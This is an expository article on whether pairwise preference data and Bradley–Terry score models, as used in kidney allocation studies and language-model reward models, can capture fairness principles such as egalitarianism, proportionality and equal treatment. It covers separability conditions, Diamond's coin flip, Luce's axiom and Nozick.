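# Pairwise preference data and distributional fairness in AI decision rules

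## Decision rules, pairwise comparisons and three fairness principles

Pairwise preference data are records of people's choices between two options, such as two patients or two replies. Designers collect these records to learn how people want an automated system to behave, then build a rule that makes similar choices in new situations. Distributional fairness concerns who ends up with how much once the rule has run for a while. A transplant network could make a thousand sensible-looking choices between two patients and still give hardly any kidneys to one kind of patient. So it matters whether people's answers about single choices also reflect their views on the overall distribution.

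A *case* is one input to the system, such as one kidney and two patients who could receive it. A *decision rule* is a function that picks one permitted output for every possible case, including cases that never come up. In symbols, if $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ is the set of outputs permitted in case $x$, a rule $F$ assigns each $x$ an output $F(x)$ in $\mathcal{Y}(x)$.

A designer can ask people about rules in two ways. In a *local comparison*, people see one case and two permitted outputs and say which output is better there, with no reference to other cases. In a *rule-level comparison*, they compare two whole rules, or the rules' overall results. Local comparisons take far fewer questions. With twenty cases and two permitted outputs in each, twenty questions cover every local comparison, but there are more than a million different rules.

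### From answers to a rule

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) carried out the whole procedure on a small scale in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. They recruited 289 people online and asked them to choose which of two fictional patients should receive a single kidney. The patients differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and general health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). These traits give eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs, and every participant answered all 28.

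Participants had to choose one of the two patients, so they could not answer "I can't choose" or "that depends on who got the last ten kidneys". A pair can be hard to decide even when considered on its own. The interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) included a pair designed so that one trait favoured patient A and another favoured patient B, and the researchers expected people to struggle with it. Some exercises, however, allow ties. In *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys*, Larkin (2022) reports on 431 people, most of them transplant professionals, who compared pairs of patient profiles for the US transplant network on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9. They still could not give an answer that depended on other cases.

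The next step turns answers into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It gives each option $i$ a positive score $p_i$ and sets the chance that a respondent picks $i$ over $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary patients; call them K, L and M. Out of 100 respondents for each pair, 63 pick K over L, 72 pick K over M and 58 pick L over M. The best-fitting scores are 1.00 for K, 0.57 for L and 0.40 for M, so the model puts the chance of picking K over L at

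$$\frac{1.00}{1.00 + 0.57} \approx 0.64.$$

The observed share was 0.63. The fit is slightly off because only the ratios between scores matter, which leaves two free parameters to fit three frequencies.

Since only ratios matter, a score does not measure moral importance. In the real survey, the 30-year-old light drinker in good health scored 1, and the same patient with cancer in remission scored about 0.24. Freedman and colleagues warn against concluding that saving the healthy patient is more than four times as important. The gap reflects how rarely respondents chose another profile over the top one.

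Machine-learning texts usually write the same formula with $V = \ln p$:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V(x,y) - V(x,y'))}}.$$

Fitting the scores is then logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. A *score model* is any model that gives each output in a case one number and explains choices by noisy differences between those numbers.

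The notation $V(x,y)$ rests on two implicit assumptions. The first is that a preference depends on the quality of each member of the pair and not on any interaction between them. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) states this assumption explicitly in applying Bradley–Terry to computer-generated images. The second is case separability, the condition that what the rule does in other cases cannot enter $V(x,y)$.

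With the scores in hand, the designer has the system choose the highest-scoring permitted output in every case:

$$\hat{F}(x) = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}(x)} V(x,y).$$

Freedman and colleagues used the scores more cautiously, only to choose between matchings that gave kidneys to equally many patients, because nobody in the survey had compared, say, two patients of one kind with three of another. Even as tie-breakers, the scores had effects that added up over simulations of five years of matching. The standard algorithm matched about 62 per cent of patients whatever their profile. The adapted algorithm matched the same share overall, but it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one. Nobody asked the participants whether they would endorse that gap, since their questions were about two patients and one kidney. Freedman and colleagues present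 the work as a proof of concept and do not recommend the weights for a real exchange.

Later kidney research has kept the format. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025), for example, fits a separate model to each participant's choices between two patients. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues had staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations of the food charity 412 Food Rescue each answer 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. They then fitted a model similar to Bradley–Terry but with a different noise curve. Developers of language models use pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, so the prompt is the case and the response is the output. *Jais 2* (2026) uses more than 200,000 pairs for its Arabic-centred models, and *Olmo 3* (2025) uses between 150,000 and 260,000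 per model. Both projects train with a method that builds on the Bradley–Terry formula. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the formula is also the most common basis for reward models, which score a language model's responses during training.

In the food-donation study, the description of each organisation included the number of weeks since its last donation and the number of donations it had received in three months. A designer can therefore include some history in the case, although the respondent is still judging one donation.

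### Two recipients, two cases, four rules

The totals matter even in a very small example with two recipients, a and b, and two equally likely cases, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In each case, one indivisible good goes to either a or b. It is worth 1 to the person who gets it and 0 to the other. A rule picks a recipient in each case, so there are four rules: aa, ab, ba and bb, where the first letter is the recipient in $x_1$ and the second is the recipient in $x_2$. This gives two local comparisons (a or b in $x_1$, a or b in $x_2$) and six rule-level comparisons.

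Neither good can be split, so someone gets nothing in each case under any rule. The distribution can be even only across the two cases together.

The example and the formulas below come from a July 2026 model of preferences over decision rules. In that model, a principle is a *priority*, meaning one complete ranking of decision rules that a person takes seriously. A person may hold several priorities and weight them differently. Each priority has a utility function $u$ that assigns a number to a whole rule, with higher numbers for better rules.

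*Egalitarianism* here is the principle that the person who gets least under the whole rule should get as much as possible. (An egalitarian who minded the gap between people, and not the position of the worst-off, would need another formula.) Let $v_i(x,y)$ be the benefit to person $i$ when the rule picks $y$ in case $x$, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be the frequencies with which cases arrive. Then

$$u_{\text{egal}}(F) = 2 \cdot \min_i \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[v_i(x, F(x))\big].$$

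The expectation is person $i$'s average benefit over all the cases, and the minimum is the lowest of these averages. The factor of 2 is only for convenience. Under aa, recipient a averages 1 and b averages 0, so the rule scores 0. Under ab, each averages ½, so the rule scores 2 × ½ = 1.

*Proportionality* is the principle that each group should receive a set share of the total. With groups $G_1, \dots, G_g$ and target shares $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_g$,

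$$u_{\text{prop}}(F) = -\sum_{\ell=1}^{g} \Big( \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[F(x) \text{ gives to a member of } G_\ell\big] - \alpha_\ell \Big)^2.$$

The best possible score is 0, for a rule that hits every target exactly, and misses count by their square. Treat a and b as groups of one, each with a target of ½. Under aa, a's share is 1 and b's is 0, so both miss by ½ and the score is $-(\tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = -\tfrac12$. Under ab nobody misses. The full results are:

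| Rule | a's average | b's average | Egalitarianism | Proportionality (targets ½ and ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| ab | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| ba | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| bb | 0 | 1 | 0 | −½ |

The two principles rank the four rules identically here because of the targets chosen. If a's target were nine-tenths and b's one-tenth, aa would be the best rule by proportionality, scoring −0.02 against −0.32 for ab and ba, but it would still be joint worst by egalitarianism. The formulas also differ in that egalitarianism uses benefits, whereas this version of proportionality uses how often a group receives something, regardless of how much its members gain from it.

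*Equal treatment* is the principle that cases differing only in a protected trait should get matching outputs. It needs a list $C$ of such pairs of cases. For each pair $(x, x')$ the list also includes a dictionary $\eta$ that translates outputs in $x$ into the corresponding outputs in $x'$. The utility is the fraction of pairs on which the rule matches:

$$u_{\text{eq}}(F) = \frac{\text{number of pairs in } C \text{ for which } \eta(F(x)) = F(x')}{\text{number of pairs in } C}.$$

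A rule that matches on every pair scores 1, and a rule that matches on none scores 0.

An illustration needs more than recipients a and b, because neither is the other's counterpart. The 2026 model therefore adds a recipient a′, who is identical to a except for belonging to a different protected group. In one case the good can go to a or b, and in the other it can go to a′ or b. The dictionary translates a into a′ and leaves b unchanged. There are again four rules. Rule aa′ chooses a in the first case and a′ in the second, while bb chooses b in both. The choices in each of these rules match under the dictionary, so both rules score 1. Rules ab and ba′ score 0 because they treat a and a′ differently against the same rival.

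Equal treatment therefore allows both a and a′ to get nothing. The egalitarian formula does not help to choose among these four rules either. With two goods and three people, someone always gets nothing, so all four rules score 0.

### Three meanings of "encode"

Someone who asks whether pairwise comparisons can encode egalitarianism might be asking about the model, about the data or about the finished rule.

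In the example with a and b, a score model consists of four numbers: $V(x_1,a)$, $V(x_1,b)$, $V(x_2,a)$ and $V(x_2,b)$. Each rule's total is the sum of the relevant two, so the total for aa is $V(x_1,a) + V(x_2,a)$. The model can *represent* egalitarianism if some choice of the four numbers ranks the four rules in the same order as $u_{\text{egal}}$ does. Whether such a choice exists is a question of algebra and does not involve respondents.

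In the statistical sense, the data *identify* the principle if unlimited answers to both local questions would determine it. Suppose one respondent gives nearly all the weight to egalitarianism and another gives it none, but their other priorities are the same. An analyst can tell them apart only if they would answer the local questions with different frequencies. Otherwise, neither more answers of the same kind nor a more sophisticated fitting method would help.

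Finally, the learned rule may or may not *obey* the principle. In the example, this depends on whether $\hat{F}$ is one of ab and ba or one of aa and bb. An auditor can find out by running the rule, without knowing anything about anyone's values. Lee and colleagues ran a similar check on past donations and found that their algorithm spread the food more equitably than the charity's human dispatchers had, without hurting efficiency, measured by the distance donations travelled.

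The answers can differ. A respondent with no interest in equality might happen to think that a deserves the first good and b the second. The learned rule is then ab, which gets the maximum score on the egalitarian formula, even though the respondent holds no egalitarian principle for the data to identify. Conversely, an analyst who knew the formulas for all of a person's priorities might detect in the person's answers a principle that a score model cannot represent.

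Preference-learning studies often report how accurately a model predicts further comparisons, but that accuracy does not settle any of these questions. Lee and colleagues tested the fitted models on 50 new comparisons per participant, and the models matched between 56 and 94 per cent of the answers. For one participant, the director of a shelter and food pantry, the fitted model matched 90 per cent of his answers, while a scoring rule he had written himself matched 76 per cent. He still chose his own rule, because he thought policy should rest on defined principles and not on case-by-case decisions.

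## Which independence conditions the fairness principles break

Theorists use "independence" for several conditions that are easy to confuse. Each requires that a comparison not depend on a particular factor: what the rule does in other cases, how unaffected people fare, how a coin might have landed, or which other options were available. A fairness principle can satisfy some of these conditions and break others. Case separability is the condition that matters for score models.

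### Case separability and the score model

To test a priority for case separability, change a rule's output in one case and leave the rest of the rule alone. The rest is the *background rule*, meaning what the rule does in every case other than the one in question. Write $F_{x \to y}$ for rule $F$ with its output in case $x$ changed to $y$. For a priority with utility $u$, the gain from choosing $y$ over $y'$ in case $x$ is

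$$\Delta^F(y,y';x) = u(F_{x \to y}) - u(F_{x \to y'}).$$

The gain has the superscript $F$ because it may change with the background rule. The formulas for the three fairness principles come from the model in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026). Flanigan and Si call a priority *perfectly separable* if the gain is the same number for every background rule. They also mention a weaker version in which only the sign has to stay the same, so the same output wins under every background rule, though perhaps by a different margin.

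Many ordinary priorities are perfectly separable, but this can depend on how they are scored. "Save the most people" is perfectly separable when the score is the frequency with which a rule picks the larger of two groups. Switching one case from the smaller group to the larger then raises the score by that case's frequency, whatever the rule does in other cases. Flanigan and Si also give an all-or-nothing version, which scores 1 if the rule picks the larger group in every case and 0 otherwise. This version is not perfectly separable, because the same switch raises the score by 1 if the rule picks the larger group in every other case and by 0 if it does not.

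Flanigan and Si prove that if they remove indecision from their model, its perfectly separable part is exactly the class of score models. In the general model, a respondent can be in conflict, with strong reasons for both outputs, or indifferent, with hardly any reason for either. A score model can't represent either state, because a respondent who gives two outputs equal scores picks at random. Without indecision, every score function $V$ has a matching set of perfectly separable priorities, and every such set has a matching $V$. A score function and its matching priorities give the same probability of each answer to every local comparison, and they have the same best rule.

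To go from scores to priorities, we can use a single priority whose utility is the total score, $u(F) = \sum_x V(x, F(x))$. If two rules differ only in case $x$, their other terms cancel, so the gain from choosing $y$ instead of $y'$ is $V(x,y) - V(x,y')$ for every background rule.

The other direction takes a telescoping sum. Start from any rule $F^0$ and turn it into a rule $F$ one case at a time. Let $x_1, \dots, x_\ell$ be the cases where the two rules differ, and let $F^t$ be the rule after the first $t$ changes, so that $F^\ell = F$. Then

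$$u(F) - u(F^0) = \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \big[u(F^t) - u(F^{t-1})\big],$$

because every intermediate utility appears once with a plus and once with a minus. So far this is true of any priority. Perfect separability comes in at the next step. Change number $t$ affects only case $x_t$, and its gain does not depend on the background rule, so it would have been worth just as much as a change to the original $F^0$:

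$$u(F^t) - u(F^{t-1}) = u(F^0_{x_t \to F(x_t)}) - u(F^0).$$

The right-hand side involves one case and the output chosen there, which is what a per-case score needs. Define $V(x,y) = u(F^0_{x \to y})$. With $n$ cases in all, adding up gives

$$\sum_x V(x,F(x)) = u(F) + (n-1)\,u(F^0).$$

The last term is the same for every $F$, so the total score ranks the rules exactly as $u$ does. If a person has several separable priorities, the analyst builds one score function for each and adds them using the person's weights.

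The example with recipients a and b includes a case where the construction works and one where it fails. Suppose someone cares only about how often a gets the good. Then aa is worth 1, ab and ba are worth ½, and bb is worth 0. Starting from bb, the scores are $V(x_1,a) = u(ab) = ½$ and $V(x_2,a) = u(ba) = ½$, with 0 for b in both cases. The scores for aa add up to 1, which matches its value.

Under egalitarianism, ab and ba are worth 1 and the other two rules 0. If we start from bb again, giving a the good in either case raises the utility from 0 to 1, so $V(x_1,a) = V(x_2,a) = 1$. Although aa is tied for worst, its total is 2, the highest of the four, because the sum double-counts the benefit of giving a something rather than nothing.

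### Why the three principles fail

A cleverer choice of scores would not help. In any score model the four rules satisfy

$$\text{total}(aa) + \text{total}(bb) = \text{total}(ab) + \text{total}(ba),$$

because each side adds up the same four scores. If ab and ba both beat aa and bb, the right-hand side would have to be larger than the left. So no four numbers rank the rules as egalitarianism does, and the same goes for proportionality with targets of ½ and ½, which gives the same ranking.

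The gains show where the trouble comes from. Consider the choice between a and b in $x_1$. If b gets the good in $x_2$, choosing a raises the egalitarian utility from 0 to 1. If a gets the good in $x_2$, choosing a lowers it from 1 to 0. The sign flips, so egalitarianism breaks the weaker version of separability too. For proportionality the two gains are +½ and −½. (Gains that balance exactly, as these do, make a priority *perfectly inseparable*.)

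Proportionality is less of a problem when the targets are lopsided. With targets of nine-tenths for a and one-tenth for b, bb is the worst rule, at −1.62. Giving a the first good gains 1.30 if b gets the second and 0.30 if a does. Perfect separability still fails because the gain varies, but a is the better choice either way, and scores of 1 for a and 0 for b rank all four rules correctly. In this two-good example, the sign of the gain depends on who gets the other good only if a's target lies between a quarter and three-quarters.

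Equal treatment breaks independence even though it involves no totals, because the better choice in one case depends on the choice in just one other case. In the example with a and its counterpart a′, choosing a in the first case produces a match if the rule chooses a′ in the second, and a mismatch if it chooses b there. The gain from choosing a rather than b in the first case is therefore +1 or −1, depending on the second choice. The utilities of aa′ and bb sum to 2 and those of ab and ba′ sum to 0, but a score model would have to make the two sums equal.

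Beyond these small examples, Flanigan and Si prove a general result for egalitarianism with three or more recipients and any number of goods. They assume that every pair of recipients competes for every good, every case has some chance of arising, and people benefit only from goods they receive themselves. Under these conditions, the better output in every local comparison depends on the background rule. For a question about *a* and *b*, the background rule can give *a* nothing elsewhere but give everyone else at least one good. Then *a* is the only person who might end up with nothing, so the egalitarian utility is above zero only if *a* gets this good. Swapping the names gives a background rule under which *b* should get it.

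The result has exceptions when the choice is between groups of people. If the worst-off person belongs to both groups, that person benefits whichever group the rule picks, so the background rule cannot favor one group over the other for that person's sake.

The worry is familiar from committee elections, where a voter's opinion of one candidate may depend on who else gets in.

### Fairness inside one case

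Case separability is compatible with a concern for equality as such. Suppose a case consists of ten units of food to divide between a and b. A designer can score each division by its smaller share, which gives 5 for an even split, 3 for 7–3 and 0 for 10–0. This is an ordinary per-case score, so local comparisons can reveal it and a score model can represent it. Fairness judged on the division within a single case is called *within-case fairness*.

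*Across-case fairness*, judged on totals or patterns over many cases, can rank rules in the opposite order. Over two such cases, one rule might split the food 7–3 both times, while another gives all ten units to a the first time and to b the second. The per-case scores add up to 6 for the first rule and 0 for the second. But the first rule leaves a with 14 units and b with 6, while the second leaves each with 10. A respondent who prefers 7–3 to 10–0 in a single case may still prefer taking turns overall. With indivisible goods, as in the four-rule example, only across-case fairness is possible.

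Learning about inequality within a single case can still be difficult, for a different reason. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows that one pairwise comparison per voter is enough to find the candidate that gives the highest total welfare. It does not reveal how widely welfare is spread among the voters, so it cannot support an objective that penalises inequality. Two comparisons per voter, or one graded comparison, are enough for that. Flanigan and Si point out that this problem is separate from inseparability, because the objective judges a single candidate. One more answer from each voter solves it, but extra answers do not change the algebra of the four rules.

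### Person separability

*Person separability* requires that the ranking of two distributions not depend on how well off people are if they fare the same in both. If a policy raises one person's benefit from 5 to 9 and leaves a neighbour's unchanged, whether this counts as an improvement cannot depend on the size of the neighbour's benefit.

The table scores distributions in which a neighbour has a benefit of 1 and then 10. It uses *maximin*, which compares only the lowest benefit, the sum of the square roots of the benefits, and the Gini index, a measure of inequality where lower values mean more equality. For two people with benefits $r$ and $s$, the Gini index is $|r-s| / (2(r+s))$.

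| | (1, 5) | (1, 9) | (10, 5) | (10, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest benefit | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Sum of square roots | 3.24 | 4.00 | 5.40 | 6.16 |
| Gini index | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Maximin violates the condition that a ranking should not depend on the level of a person whom the choice doesn't affect. It ranks (1, 5) and (1, 9) as a tie but (10, 9) above (10, 5), even though the first person is unaffected in both comparisons. The violation is mild because the unaffected person's level can turn a clear preference into a tie but can never reverse it.

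The Gini index does reverse its ranking of the same change, depending on what other people have. When one person moves from 5 to 9, the distribution becomes less equal if their neighbour has 1 and more equal if their neighbour has 10. Anyone who cares about gaps between people should expect this, because the size of a gap depends on what both people have.

The usual repair for maximin is *leximin*, which compares the worst-off people first, then the second worst-off if they tie, and so on. Leximin ranks (1, 9) above (1, 5) and (10, 9) above (10, 5), and it satisfies person separability in general. It favours the distribution with fewer people at the lowest benefit level where the two distributions have different numbers of people. An unaffected person adds one to both counts at the same level, so the ranking doesn't change.

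The square-root row uses a *prioritarian* sum, in which a unit of benefit counts for more the less its recipient already has. Any concave function, meaning one that rises ever more slowly, has this effect. The neighbour's term is the same in both distributions and cancels, so the improvement is worth 0.76 whatever the neighbour has.

A prioritarian sum is therefore separable across persons, but it is not separable across cases if the square root applies to each person's total. Of the four rules, aa gives person a two goods and person b none, for a sum of √2 + 0 ≈ 1.41, and bb gives the same sum. Rules ab and ba give each person one good, for a sum of 2. A good adds 1 to the sum if it goes to someone with nothing but only about 0.41 if it goes to someone who already has one, so its value in $x_1$ depends on what happens in $x_2$. Leximin applied to totals also ranks ab and ba above the other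 two rules, so it fails case separability in the same way.

The designer could restore case separability by taking the square root within each case and then adding the results, but all four rules would then score 2, which removes the reason to spread the goods.

Scoring equality separately in each case can also produce perverse choices. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, give an example with two equally likely outcomes of a chance event, which also works for two equally common cases. One rule gives two people 9 and 81 in the first case and 81 and 9 in the second. The other gives them 25 and 64, then 64 and 25. The sum of square roots in each case is 12 for the first rule and 13 for the second, so the second rule wins. But both people do worse under the second rule in the long run, averaging 44.5 instead of 45.

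Case separability does not imply person separability either. For example, a rule can score each ten-unit division by its smaller share and add up the scores over all cases. This rule is separable across cases, but within each case it is maximin, which is not separable across persons.

Proportionality passes the person test only for whole groups. Its formula has one term per group, so the term for a group that fares the same under both rules cancels out, but an unaffected person within a group does not cancel out in this way. Suppose p and q form one group, r and s form the other, and each group has a target of one half. One good has already gone to p or s, and another must go to q or r. Proportionality gives the second good to r if p got the first, and to q if s did. The choice between q and r therefore depends on what p and s received, even though it does not affect them.

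Equal treatment can score two rules differently even when they produce the same distribution, so it does not rank distributions. Suppose the two counterpart cases come up on Monday and again on Tuesday. One rule picks a and a′ on Monday and b in both cases on Tuesday. Another picks a and b on Monday, then b and a′ on Tuesday. Each rule gives one good to a, one to a′ and two to b, but the first scores 1 for equal treatment and the second scores 0.

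Writers on fair division use a related condition called consistency, which concerns what happens when a rule divides a subgroup's combined shares again.

### Diamond's coin flip

In decision theory, independence is usually a condition on preferences between lotteries. If one lottery is better than another, the first should remain better when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory includes this condition, and Leonard Savage's version is the sure-thing principle. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) treat both as a single separability condition, under which a comparison of two options depends only on the events where their results differ.

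In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to argue for utilitarianism. If individuals and an impartial observer all satisfy the axioms, and the observer respects unanimous preferences, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with an example about two people and one indivisible good. The observer thinks it equally good for either person to have it, so Harsanyi's sum is the same whether the observer tosses a fair coin or gives the good to the first person. Diamond held that the coin toss is better because it gives the second person a "fair shake".

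No choice of numbers gets round this. If a rule picks a with probability $p$ and b otherwise, its expected score is

$$p\,V(x,a) + (1-p)\,V(x,b),$$

which is an average of two numbers and cannot exceed both of them. If the scores differ, the coin flip does worse than the better recipient. If they are equal, the coin flip ties with both. A system that maximises expected score can toss a coin to break a tie, but it can never have a positive reason to toss one.

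Giving up full expected utility does little to resolve the conflict with fairness. In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) trace the conflict to a weaker condition, State Dominance, under which two options are equally good if their results are equally good in every possible state of the world. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, one person gets the good and the other does not, so by State Dominance the coin toss cannot be better than giving the good directly to one of them.

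Diamond's table of results has the same structure as the four-rule example, with heads and tails in place of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The coin flip corresponds to rule ab and the outright gift to rule aa. But a coin lands only one way, while cases $x_1$ and $x_2$ both occur. This difference matters because Paul Samuelson defended independence over lotteries on the ground that heads and tails cannot both happen, so what one would have brought should not affect the value of the other. Bradley and Stefánsson reply in their 2015 paper that what might have happened does matter to most people, who would think it less bad for a patient to die without a kidney if that patient had first had a fair chance of getting one.

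Whoever wins that dispute, Samuelson's argument does not support case separability, because if a gets both goods, b has actually gone without twice. A person can accept independence over lotteries and still reject case separability. *On the fair division of a random object (2019)* makes the connection in the other direction, treating a one-off random allocation as a decision taken many times, and uses this to justify judging fairness by people's expected benefits.

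Economists call fairness in expected benefits *ex ante* and fairness in final results *ex post*. The two can conflict. Mongin and Pivato take an example from Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico in which one policy gives two people benefits of 3 and 1 whichever way a coin lands. Another gives them 4 and 0 on heads, and 0 and 4 on tails. The second policy is fairer ex ante because each person's expected benefit is 2, but the first gives more equal results however the coin lands.

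Whether a fairness principle breaks independence over lotteries depends on whether it judges final results or expected benefits. In a coin toss between the whole rules aa and bb, egalitarianism scored by final results gives 0 for either rule, so the average is 0 and independence holds. Scored by expected benefits, each person has ½ and the utility is 1, higher than for either rule alone, so independence fails. Equal treatment behaves the same way. A toss between ab and ba′ gives a and a′ the same even chance against b, although each of those rules treats them differently. Judging final results, as ex post views do, also has a drawback. In *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances*, Stefánsson defends the principle that, other things being equal, it is better to raise the survival chance of the person more likely to die. He argues that standard ex post views, including prioritarianism, cannot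 accommodate the moral judgements behind this principle.

### Describing the outcome again

Harsanyi answered Diamond that an impartial observer must meet the ordinary standards of rationality. Amartya Sen pointed out that this begs the question, since Diamond's example was meant to test those standards. Harsanyi's more interesting reply was that chance has already settled who is who before either procedure begins, and once the observer counts this "great lottery of life", the extra coin toss adds nothing.

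The reply most relevant to score models, made by the philosopher John Broome among others, is that Diamond described the outcomes in too little detail. On this view, "b goes without after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "b goes without", and may be a better one. Preferring the toss then no longer conflicts with State Dominance.

Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, formalizes the idea by making the allocation procedure part of what people value. In his example, each person's utility is the square root of their chance of getting the good. Giving it to one person yields a total of 1 + 0 = 1, while a fair coin toss yields √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41. The social total is still a sum of utilities, and independence still holds for lotteries *between* procedures.

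Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, makes a similar distinction to defend independence. People may value a public coin toss because they care about how others treat them. He argues that a secret toss doesn't provide this benefit, so an arbitrator has no reason to prefer it to a direct decision. Peitler thinks much of the coin's remaining appeal comes from its use as a tie-breaker or as a guard against a biased arbitrator. In his view, fairness requires equal consideration for everyone, but not necessarily equal expected outcomes. His argument will not persuade someone who thinks a secret toss still gives the loser a real chance.

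For a score model, the redescription means adding the toss as a third output with its own score, $V(x,\text{toss})$, which can be higher than $V(x,a)$ and $V(x,b)$. The model can then represent Diamond's preference, but the designer has to ask about the toss directly because its score no longer follows from the other two. In the 2023 paper, Bradley and Stefánsson find the reply partly right but warn that someone still has to decide how to redescribe the outcomes, and that it is not obvious this can always be done without contradiction.

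The same kind of redescription would make case separability hold, but the condition would then be useless. Suppose "a gets the good in $x_1$" became "a gets the good in $x_1$ and b gets it in $x_2$". Each output would then contain its own background rule, and any priority at all would count as separable. With twenty cases and two outputs in each, every output would have more than half a million versions, one for each way of settling the other nineteen cases. No one could distinguish those versions by asking questions that describe a single case.

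### Luce's choice axiom

Another independence condition that often comes up in work on language models is *Luce's choice axiom*, which requires that adding options to a menu not change the ratio between the chances of choosing any two options already on it. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, illustrate its weakness with guesses at a person's favourite pet. If "dog" and "cat" are equally popular, each has a chance of one half. If "feline" is then added with the same score, the standard extension of Bradley–Terry to larger menus gives each word a chance of one third, so the chance of "dog" falls even though "feline" is only a synonym for "cat".

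The flaw matters when annotators see more than two responses. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on questions that each had one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The model scored the GPT-3.5 responses higher, even when a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's. Vote splitting is enough to produce this result. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer GPT-4's style and choose at random among its three responses, each gets about 23 per cent of the vote, while the GPT-3.5 response gets 30 per cent.

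Luce's axiom does not involve other cases. In the four-rule example, every menu has just two options, so the axiom imposes no constraint, yet egalitarianism still fails case separability. Replacing Bradley–Terry's logistic noise with normal noise gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which breaks Luce's axiom on menus of three or more options but is still a score model and assumes case separability. Luce's axiom is also called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", the same name as Kenneth Arrow's condition on how a group combines its members' rankings.

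### The principles against the conditions

Luce's axiom has no column in the table because it constrains the probabilities of answers, whereas the principles rank rules or distributions. "Fails" means the principle violates the condition in at least one example. The lottery column applies each principle to people's chances or expected benefits. A principle that instead scores final results and then averages the scores automatically satisfies independence.

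| Principle | Case separability | Person separability | Independence over lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Smallest share in each case, added up | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Egalitarianism (maximin on totals) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Leximin on totals | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Prioritarian sum over totals | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Gini index of totals | Fails | Fails | Fails |
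| Proportionality | Fails | Holds between groups, fails within them | Fails |
| Equal treatment | Fails | Does not apply | Fails |

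## Nozick on patterned principles and small test cases

Most of the principles in the table that fail case separability judge the totals people end up with. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) argued that people's holdings are just if they came about by just steps, whatever the totals. He also defended testing principles of justice on small examples. Both positions give much less support than they first appear to for learning people's values from local comparisons, one case at a time.

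### Historical, end-result and patterned principles

Nozick's own account, the *entitlement theory*, covers how people come to own things that nobody owned before, how they transfer what they own, and how to correct past wrongs such as theft. He leaves the details open. A distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they hold, and it stays just as long as people change it only by legitimate steps.

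He compares this with logic, where valid steps from true premises lead only to true conclusions. But a conclusion is true if someone *could* have deduced it from true premises, whereas a thief does not become entitled to the loot just because the victims could have given it to him. Justice depends on what actually happened, which makes the theory *historical*.

Under an *end-result principle*, justice depends only on the structure of who has what. If a has ten and b has five, that is exactly as just as a having five and b having ten. Such a principle can take past shares into account without being historical. Nozick classes as end-result the view of an egalitarian who gives someone more now to make up for less earlier, because a record of past shares does not show how people came by them.

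A *patterned principle* makes shares vary with some trait, such as merit or need, or with a weighted sum of traits. Distribution by moral merit is both patterned and historical, since merit depends on what people have done. Distribution by IQ is patterned but not historical. Nozick's entitlement theory is historical but not patterned, because no single trait explains a set of holdings that came from wages, gifts, interest and gambling. Nozick later stretches "pattern" to cover designs that combine several end-result principles. Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick’s Libertarian Theory of Justice*, finds these distinctions somewhat confused. He thinks Nozick's real target is any theory that is not purely procedural, meaning any theory that doesn't base a distribution's justice entirely on a just starting point and just steps.

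Egalitarianism is an end-result principle. It gives rules aa and bb the same score because they differ only in who gets everything.

Proportionality is patterned because shares follow group membership, and it can rank two rules differently when an end-result principle must rank them equally. If the target for a is much higher than the target for b, aa scores better than bb, although the two distributions have the same structure. A target may also have a historical reason, as when a hospital sets a higher target for a group because it used to turn members of that group away. This resembles the third part of Nozick's theory, on rectifying past injustice, although he would start from the particular injustices and estimate what people would have held without them.

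Equal treatment fits none of these classes, because it does not rank distributions. Nozick does discuss a related maxim, that differences in treatment need justifying. He sees no reason to apply it to private choices. For example, someone who goes to one cinema instead of the one next door does not owe the second owner an explanation. He accepts that the maxim applies to a government, which treats everyone through a central process and has no right to do so on a whim. An automated rule for allocating kidneys or donated food is much closer to the government case than to the private one.

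### The Wilt Chamberlain argument

In his best-known argument against patterned principles, Nozick asks the reader to suppose that everyone has exactly what the reader's favourite principle would give them, perhaps equal shares. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every home-game ticket. Over the season a million people come, and each cheerfully drops 25 cents into a box with his name on it. Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has.

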